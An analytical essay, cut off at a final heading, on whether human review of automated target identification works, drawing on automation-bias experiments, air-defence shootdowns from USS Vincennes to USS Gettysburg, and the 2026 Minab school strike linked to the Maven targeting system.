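An operator who approves nearly everything may be approving without checking, or the machine may nearly always be right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. One operator examines each case carefully but makes a few mistakes. Another rejects one in ten at random. Both approve about 900 recommendations, but the second approves about 90 of the 100 wrong ones.

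| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Approval rate | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operator | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| Random operator | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90 |

Both operators approve 90% of recommendations, but the one who decides at random lets through nine times as many errors. A low approval rate wouldn't prove that an operator is careful either, because they could reject many recommendations without looking at them.

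Investigators can learn something from an approval rate if they have an independent estimate of the machine's accuracy. If an operator approved 990 of these 1,000 recommendations, at least 90 of the approvals must have been wrong, because only 900 of the recommendations were right. But in war, investigators may not learn the machine's accuracy until much later, if at all.

Review time alone also doesn't show whether operators check the machine's answer. The short approval times that journalists have reported for Israeli targeting would be alarming if reviewers had to examine the evidence from the beginning, but less so if colleagues had already done that work. To distinguish checking from rubber-stamping, investigators need to compare how often an operator approves correct recommendations with how often they approve wrong ones. It also helps to know which evidence the operator opened and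 what they thought before seeing the machine's answer.

### Do the remedies work?

Asking operators for their own judgement first can protect them from some of the effects of time pressure. In Rieger and Manzey's first experiment, participants saw the aid's advice before they inspected the luggage, and time pressure worsened their performance just as it did for unaided people. In the second, participants saw the advice after their own inspection, and time pressure worsened only the unaided group's performance. However, this comparison of early and late advice is between two separate experiments. People with the aid also still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

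People may still defer to a machine's advice after making their own judgment. Participants in the robot experiments and both aircraft surveys answered before seeing any advice, and many then switched to a wrong answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation or showing advice only on request. They did not test such measures themselves, but they cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that encouraged analytical thinking reduced over-reliance when people planned healthy meals.

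If the system logs the operator's separate first answer along with the final decision, supervisors can also see how often the machine changes an operator's mind and, once they know what the target was, whether the change helped. But the operator can't use the machine's answer to save time on the initial judgement. That may be acceptable for a building on a target list, but not for a missile track that leaves the operator five seconds to decide.

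Telling operators how reliable a machine is can help them decide when to follow it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009) with 24 people in a simulated combat task. The aid worked like identification friend or foe (IFF) for soldiers and returned "unknown" when it got no reply. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to treat targets as hostile more appropriately than the others did.

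The reliability information has to be accurate, though. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so responding to it could not make the cadets more accurate, although Kahn and colleagues regard the response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A real force could mislead its operators in the same way if it quoted test results from different conditions. In the earlier calibration example, a score that meant 98% in testing meant only 33% once hostile tracks became rare. Operators would need reliability figures for the current traffic, with separate figures for "hostile" and "unknown" labels.

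Designers can also show more of how the machine reached its advice. In the drone-assignment experiment, this helped people use the advice more accurately, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure, perhaps because explanations take time to read.

Supervisors can also plant known errors, as *Flow-by-Flow* suggests. Airport security services do this with images of weapons in baggage X-rays. None of the target identification experiments described here tested whether planting errors reduces over-reliance, but it would at least measure how often an operator approves a wrong recommendation, which an approval rate can't. A small test can be misleading, however. An operator who approves one wrong recommendation in five has about an 11% chance of catching all of ten planted errors, but only about a 0.1% chance of catching all of 30.

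At three minutes per case, reviewing 30 planted errors would take an hour and a half, which is manageable for a team that reviews 1,000 nominated objects a day. The system would also have to keep an approved test case from reaching the people who carry out attacks. In air defence, planted tracks would delay the review of real ones during a raid, so a force would have to use them in quiet periods or exercises. Results from quiet periods could make operators look more careful than they are in a raid, when they have less time to check. Exercises could reproduce the time pressure, but crews who expect planted errors may check more carefully than usual.

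## What happened in air defence when identification went wrong under pressure?

Accident investigations provide the best public evidence of how crews judge real tracks when lives are at stake, because exercises can only imitate a raid. Six incidents between 1987 and 2024 are documented well enough to compare. In one, a crew failed to stop an attacker, and in the other five, crews shot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft.

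### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew had correctly identified the jet as Iraqi, and an American radar plane had sent them its track about an hour earlier. Iraqi jets often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran but had never attacked an American warship, so the crew expected this one to pass. It turned towards the frigate about four minutes before the first missile struck, and the crew in the control room missed the turn. The ship's radar did not pick up the missiles, and lookouts saw the danger only seconds before impact.

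Stark carried a rapid-fire gun that could shoot down missiles without an operator, but the crew had not set it to fire automatically, so the ship did nothing unless someone acted, and the result was a missed threat. Navy investigators concluded that the captain and the officer directing the watch had failed to prepare the ship to defend itself, although the rules allowed them to. Both received reprimands. Nobody doubted what the aircraft was, but the crew misjudged what it was about to do, so a deferral rule based on the classifier's uncertainty would not have helped.

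Just over a year later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe the pressure on the crew in their study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and the attack on Stark was recent. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending and that it was a military aircraft.

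Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis also identified the aircraft as civilian, which overstates what the equipment did. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded an IFF reply in the mode that airliners use, which military aircraft can also use. Crew members believed they had seen a reply in a mode that only military aircraft use, and took the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The system held the correct data, but someone had to call them up and read them correctly.

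The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship could not fire without his decision, so the airliner would have flown on if he had made none. Fogarty thought stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to an expected attack might have played a major part in the incident, and he recommended no disciplinary action.

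The crews of Stark and Vincennes made opposite mistakes, but both relied on what they expected to see when the evidence was incomplete. The loss of 37 sailors on Stark probably also made captains in the Gulf more concerned about missing a threat, and therefore readier to fire.

### Patriot and the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. The most detailed public official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. A symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming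 straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The IFF query gave the crew less information than it seemed to. Patriot's software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for recognising a hostile missile. When the crew queried the track, they were probably testing the same faulty transponder again, so the lack of a reply was not new evidence that the track was hostile.

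The other criteria were weak too, because engineers had written them very broadly to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The board thought that criteria based on the known threat from Iraq would have been much tighter. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had seen that picture.

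The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But the codes might not have saved the aircraft, because the most likely fault was a failed power supply, and a transponder without power may not respond in any mode. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know they needed to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

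Accounts of the shootdown differ on how long the crew had to decide. Some put it at less than ten seconds, and a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database calls the shot a "split-second decision". The British board's figure of about one minute is the better one to use, since the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from British and American personnel. Both descriptions could still be partly right, because a crew trained to react quickly and engage early may have used only part of that minute.

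A person could not have made a proper check in ten seconds, but a minute would have been just enough for the operator in the earlier time budget. The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have produced better evidence in this case, but it would have been dangerous if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile flying at the crew.

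The Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, so the system apparently held fire by default, and the Tornado would probably have survived if they had not responded. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and that a person confirmed the wrong label. Requiring a person's approval gave the Tornado little protection, because that person had almost no evidence that the machine had not already used.

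The official findings differ in emphasis. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed their rules, but listed those rules, the classification criteria, the training and the aircraft's route among the causes. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

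### Patriot and the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Units therefore left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so they could not fire. This improvised safeguard failed less than two weeks later.

As Hawley describes it, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot in the rush that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there, killing the pilot.

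Other accounts, including Hawley's earlier ones, describe Patriot as misclassifying the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If the 2017 version is right and there was no object behind the track, better identification of the jet would not have prevented the launch, because the jet became the target only once the interceptor was in the air.

If nobody answered, the battery would hold fire while its launchers were on standby but fire once they were ready. The order to ready the launchers had therefore become an order to engage, though the person who gave it did not intend that. The batteries were in automatic mode because ballistic missiles often leave crews too little time to get permission from a higher headquarters.

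An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias. The crew believed a ballistic missile was coming when they received the evidence that seemed sufficient to the board, and he doubts they ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

The Air Force then took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again in that phase of the war, but Hawley points out that, luckily, there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. The new rule made mistaken engagements less likely and missed threats much more likely, and the war ended before anyone learned what harm that might do.

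### Hawley on training and vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain what had gone wrong with Patriot. He wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the work, attributes the panic to the operators' role: people who have only been monitoring a system have to rebuild their situation awareness before they can decide whether to intervene. This is the reorientation step in the time budget, and it comes when the crew has the least time for it.

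Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the failures to decisions made years before the war. Designers automated Patriot's functions and left operators to handle whatever the system could not, without working out what that was or whether people could do it. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix this, and training and procedures did not reflect the warnings. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 strengthened the belief that it was reliable. Units taught crews to react quickly and to trust the system "without question".

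After 1991, the Army made it harder for crews to notice an error by reducing their training and experience and often putting inexperienced people in key positions. Training emphasised what the Army's own board called "rote drills", so a crew could pass every evaluation without learning to question a target's label. By 2003, this had predictably led to automation bias. Hawley concludes that an automated system becomes fully automated when its crew is inadequately trained, whatever its official mode.

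Hawley's diagnosis deserves weight because he made much of it in advance. A specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley himself thinks his field can predict the kinds of error that automation will cause, but not their number or timing. His account of the 2003 shootdowns is deliberately broad and does not measure how much each cause contributed. American Patriot crews, presumably with similar training, shot down nine ballistic missiles in the same war, and in those engagements a fast and trusting response was right. A better-trained crew might have questioned the Tornado's symbol, but nobody can say how likely they would have been to do so within a minute.

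The Army fixed the standby problem with a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that operators using it must explicitly consent before Patriot engages a track, so an order to get ready is no longer also an order to fire. Crews had to learn new procedures for the feature. Instructors began teaching with incidents like those of 2003 and showing trainees how to check the system's labels.

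Other changes stalled. Hawley's team demonstrated an effective training method based on repeated practice with difficult cases. The Army made extra training equipment available but did little to adopt the method. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests when events did not follow the script. The test results are valuable evidence because evaluators can know the true identity of every track.

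### Flight 752

The Patriot battery in Kuwait had a poor link to its headquarters. Communications were also a problem near Tehran on 8 January 2020, when an Iranian air-defence operator's link failed without warning. The unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting a counterattack, but it had left its airspace open to civilian traffic.

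According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew of an air defence unit had not realigned its radar with north after moving, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city from the south-west. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook it for a cruise missile.

The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach the command centre. About 20 seconds later, without a reply, the operator fired, then launched a second missile half a minute after that. The unit's procedure was to hold fire without an order, and following it would have saved the airliner. The Iranian commander also said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but the aviation authority's timeline shows about 45 seconds between detection and the first launch. As in the Tornado case, the inquiry's figure is several times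 as long as the popular one.

Iran's aviation authority attributed the shootdown to human error. A Canadian government team found no evidence that it was premeditated, but blamed the country's civil and military authorities for leaving the airspace open and for poor command and control. The only source for the misaligned radar and the lost message is the Iranian military's account, which outside investigators could not check.

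### The same automation in two services

Patriot and Aegis can both run in approval or veto mode, and both can label tracks automatically or leave the labelling to an operator. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army and Navy chose to use these functions.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Together with drill-based training and the memory of the 1991 Gulf War, this biased crews towards trusting the system. The Navy preferred to have people decide. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, even in an automatic mode, and their 1991 training manual included a warning that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

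Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's habits can determine how much its crews rely on a machine, and that neither heavy nor light reliance removes the risk. The evidence can't show which is safer, because Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles while Aegis ships faced aircraft and boats in crowded waters, and each system had only a handful of known failures. Kahn and colleagues also present Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, but the crew may not have distrusted Aegis, since people who misread a display can believe they are following it.

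The manual also shows how training in scepticism can break down under time pressure. It advised crews who got no IFF reply to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. In the earlier invented example, the lack of a reply raised the chance that a track was hostile from 1% to only about 17%. The manual's rule is dangerous when friendly aircraft are coming home, though it makes sense when most of the traffic is hostile.

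### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck and survived, and the second missile narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces had attacked the ships with drones and missiles that night after American strikes on Yemen, sooner than the Navy expected.

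Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16 is a data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Air Force Times, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. It had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired. The IFF faults were intermittent and included out-of-date information on the display, missing Mode 5 replies and a failure to match replies with tracks from other sensors, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

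An intermittent IFF fault can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because a crew that believes its IFF is working will treat a missing reply as evidence instead of ignoring it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch on Gettysburg changed while the jets were returning, and that the operators who took over did not know about the fault. At about the same time, a helicopter landing reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and the radar on an airborne early-warning plane was malfunctioning. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists these problems among the reasons the jets appeared as "unknown".

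"Unknown" should mean only that the evidence is missing. But observers on the cruiser mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, an unidentified object flying towards the carrier would probably have been an attacker. Because of this mistake, the jets went from "unknown" to "hostile" without any new evidence about them.

Gettysburg's crew had little chance to learn the carrier's routines. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a joint exercise before the deployment from ten days to two. Nobody on the cruiser had helped plan that night's strikes, and members of the watch did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. The captain was surprised to learn that commanders had switched some of the strike jets to air defence, and he called his superiors to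 voice concern.

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, but the published findings on the cruiser give no comparable figure. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes investigators' conclusion that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The captain made the decision to fire. Without a decision from him, both jets would have landed, but if they had been cruise missiles, the same hesitation could have led to the loss of a ship.

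After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer on the strike group's staff also noticed that a supposed missile had friendly tracks. Yet the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser launched both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. A slower order could still have mattered, because the cruiser was also tracking a third friendly jet, though it did not fire at it.

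The Navy judged that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team had been unable to help him regain it. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but added that action at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of the poor equipment and limited practice. The captain, Justin Hodges, gave up command on 30 January 2025. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Navy officials described this as a regular, scheduled change. The Navy says it took disciplinary or other "accountability actions" but has not published them.

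Public summaries disagree about the role of the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only insufficient joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues challenging a doubtful decision. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed, but also describes the IFF and radar faults. The investigation itself lists the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind its judgement of the captain.

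The repairs also suggest that equipment mattered. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis since the shootdown. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault had affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers. The Navy has also started 15 training initiatives.

### Was overload the cause?

The table sorts the six incidents by four possible causes. The entries are judgements based on the official findings, and most incidents had several causes.

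| Incident | Overload | Bad inputs | Lost communication | Poor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | No | Partly: radar missed the missiles | No | Partly: ship not ready |
| Vincennes | Yes: a surface battle at the same time | Mostly no: crew misread correct data | No | Unclear |
| Tornado | No: one track | Yes: silent IFF, broad criteria | Yes: limited link to headquarters | Yes |
| F/A-18 in 2003 | Unclear | Yes: false track | Partly: misunderstood order | Yes |
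| Flight 752 | No: one track | Yes: misaligned radar | Yes: message never arrived | Probably |
| Gettysburg | Partly: attack and distractions | Yes: IFF and Link 16 faults | Partly: unheeded calls | Yes |

Only Vincennes is a clear case of overload, and its crew was overloaded by a surrounding battle rather than a long queue of tracks. The Patriot crew in Kuwait and the Iranian operator each had to judge one object. Better queue management would not have saved either aircraft, nor would a rule deferring more cases to a person, because a person was already deciding. The Patriot crew and the Iranian operator needed a source of evidence that did not share the machine's fault, such as a working link to someone who could see the whole airspace.

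Operators' expectations contributed to most of the incidents but do not fit any of the four columns. Stark's crew expected an Iraqi jet to be harmless. The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg and the Iranian operator expected an attack, and each interpreted an ambiguous or misleading track accordingly. More training on the equipment would not necessarily change this.

Friendly fire also brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026 and an F-16 on 4 December. The F-16 loss is too recent for an official finding. Neither event can be classified this way until investigators establish what the crews saw, what they believed and how long they had.

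### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study cases in which a crew made a mistake. If an operator doubts a hostile label and does not fire on a friendly jet, there may be nothing to investigate. Accident reports therefore cannot show how often crews make mistakes, or how often human review prevents them.

In 2003, two of 11 American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the Army considered unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Neither figure measures how often crews misjudged friendly tracks. The first leaves out any false labels that crews correctly rejected, and the second includes many sorties that never came near a battery. Calculating the crews' error rate would require knowing how often Patriot presented a friendly aircraft as hostile and what the crew then did.

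The same gap makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose nine in ten crews have had the same inadequate training. Even if training made no difference, all five crews in a sample of five accidents would be poorly trained about 59% of the time. Other Navy ships had the IFF fault found on Gettysburg, and the Navy had more than 30 surface warships in sustained combat operations. Comparing Gettysburg with ships that had the same fault but recognised returning jets correctly would show much more about what protects a crew than studying Gettysburg again.

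Investigators also choose where to stop looking for causes. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis about the Tornado, McCarthy (2013) argues that accident analyses often stop once they find an operator to blame, because it is hard to identify an event that led a person to a particular decision. He also notes that unsafe interactions between parts can cause an accident even when no individual part has failed. The British board went beyond the crew and examined rules, routes and software. Its conclusions are still judgements about what would probably have happened otherwise, and investigators who already know that a track was friendly can easily overestimate how clear this was at the time.

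Recordings of ordinary operations could supply the missing cases. Aegis recordings let Fogarty's team compare what the system registered on Vincennes with what the crew reported. Recordings from uneventful days could show how often crews overrule a wrong identification, how long they take and what they look at first. Armed forces would have to keep and label those recordings, even when nothing went wrong.

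## Does human review hold up when AI produces targets in bulk?

Reaction speed matters less in reviewing a list of buildings, depots and launch sites than in air defence. The main limits on human review are the length of the list and the age of the information behind it. A reviewer can spend an hour on a target and still wrongly approve it if the newest photograph in the file is ten years old.

The best-documented American target-identification system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after staff protests, and the data company Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two parts. One is computer vision that detects people, vehicles and other objects in images and video. The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites, radar and text on one screen. A report that Maven "found"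 a target may therefore mean that the software detected an object in an image, or that it retrieved a record someone wrote years earlier.

### Review minutes per target

The time available for each target depends on three numbers:

**review minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked per day × 60 / targets per day**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day on a list that grows by 1,000 targets a day. To keep up, they can spend an average of 12 minutes on each target. If the rules require two people to check each target independently, each reviewer has six minutes per target.

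Suppose it takes 30 minutes to establish whether a site is still in military use, by finding a recent image, comparing it with older ones and searching public records. Doing that for all 1,000 targets would take 500 hours a day, and the team has 200. The team could instead spend two minutes per target reading the date of the newest evidence, then fully check only the targets with old evidence. It would have time for 333 full checks a day, enough if no more than a third of the targets rest on old evidence. If half do, 167 targets a day miss the full check they need, and someone has to decide whether to drop them, delay them or approve them anyway.

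This is a deferral rule that uses the age of the evidence instead of the classifier's confidence score. The score may not help here, because a clear photograph of a barracks can score highly even if the building has since changed use. If one site in 100 changes its use each year, nearly 10% of ten-year-old records will describe a use that has ended. Giving reviewers more time with the same record doesn't help either. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had the same problem when they queried a transponder that the software had already recorded as silent.

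Checking targets is much easier before a war. A force with 5,000 targets on file could recheck each one every year by doing about 14 a day, which would take seven hours at half an hour per target. Checking becomes difficult when nobody has done this and a campaign needs a thousand targets at once.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

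That is one target about every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer to check each one. Several teams could have worked in parallel, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for years. The number of reviewers and the hours they spent are not public.

On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths, while other counts range from 168 to about 175. Around 120 of the dead were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times reports that, according to Amnesty International's satellite analysis, the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

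The press accounts agree that old information was a main cause. Just Security writes that a preliminary military inquiry reportedly traced the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post's sources, in a story also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thought the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, investigators learned that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The strike's planners missed the analyst's note, and the relevant computer systems did not share data.

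Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains why a later review might not have caught the mistake. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have noticed them only by comparing recent images with older ones. Without that comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison.

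A more serious allegation came in July, when three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this directly contributed to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If the sources are right, officials knew of the danger and chose to go ahead without the check. Extra reviewers would have helped only if officials skipped it for lack of time.

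A shortage of time is plausible. The Washington Post reported that planners had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and that some of the intelligence was several years old. But Newswav, which relays that report, says it is unclear whether the school was among the additions. The site had changed about a decade before the strike, so the military had years to correct the record before any rush began.

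### What part did Maven play?

Reports disagree about Maven's role in the strike on the Minab school in Iran. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on a common kind of human mistake in war. The Times also reported that Claude, the Anthropic language model used alongside Maven, helps intelligence officers find points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve the Claude-based tool.

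Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

These statements could all be true. If a database listed the building as part of a naval base, Maven could have recommended it because of that entry. Officials could then blame the people who failed to update the entry, and Palantir could say that its software had worked as designed. That would leave open whether software that ranks targets should put one near the top of the list without warning that the evidence is ten years old. Maven could also have contributed less directly, by producing so many targets that reviewers had little time for each. No public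 evidence confirms or rules that out.

Most of the people giving these accounts also have interests to protect. The anonymous officials work for the organisation under investigation, and Palantir sells the software. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, Newswav reports. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same post, believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. If he is right, the system was in approval mode, but that doesn't establish what the person looked at. In laboratory studies, people often approved wrong advice, especially when they had no independent evidence to check it against.

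The Pentagon could resolve some of this by publishing its findings. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that officials would withhold it until after the 3 November election. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

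### Somalia before and after Maven

One disputed strike can't show whether bulk targeting makes mistakes more common. The closest thing to a statistical test is Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, which the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and The Intercept published jointly in November 2026. Maven reached a base there in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) is the source for the first, second and fourth rows below, and the third follows from them.

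| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are due to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 are due to more deaths per strike.

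The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. If "1 in 7" means nine strikes of 64 and "more than 1 in 5" means about 31 of 153, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be chance. A system meant to find more targets faster would be expected to produce such an increase, but there is another obvious explanation for it.

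In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed a requirement for near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

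The "before" period also includes nine months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison less clear. Splitting that period at March 2017 would help show whether strikes had already surged by the autumn, in which case the new rules would be the likelier cause. It would be even better to compare with a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven had not arrived.

The death counts depend on which reports one accepts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with fair or confirmed evidence, and 244 to 407 from all allegations. The US military has confirmed five. Shabibi's minimum counts for the two periods total 104, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so Shabibi's analysis probably includes some incidents with weaker evidence. If local reporting improved after 2017, part of the rise could come from better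 records.

Shabibi acknowledges other causes and says AI's effect is nearly impossible to establish because of secrecy about which strikes used it. The firmer conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. Manson writes that Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%, though Bot Mutiny notes that these figures were not specific to Somalia.

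An accurate detection can also lead to a disputed strike. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but people still had to establish who was inside, and every additional vehicle that software detects adds to that work.

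### Lavender and the 20-second review

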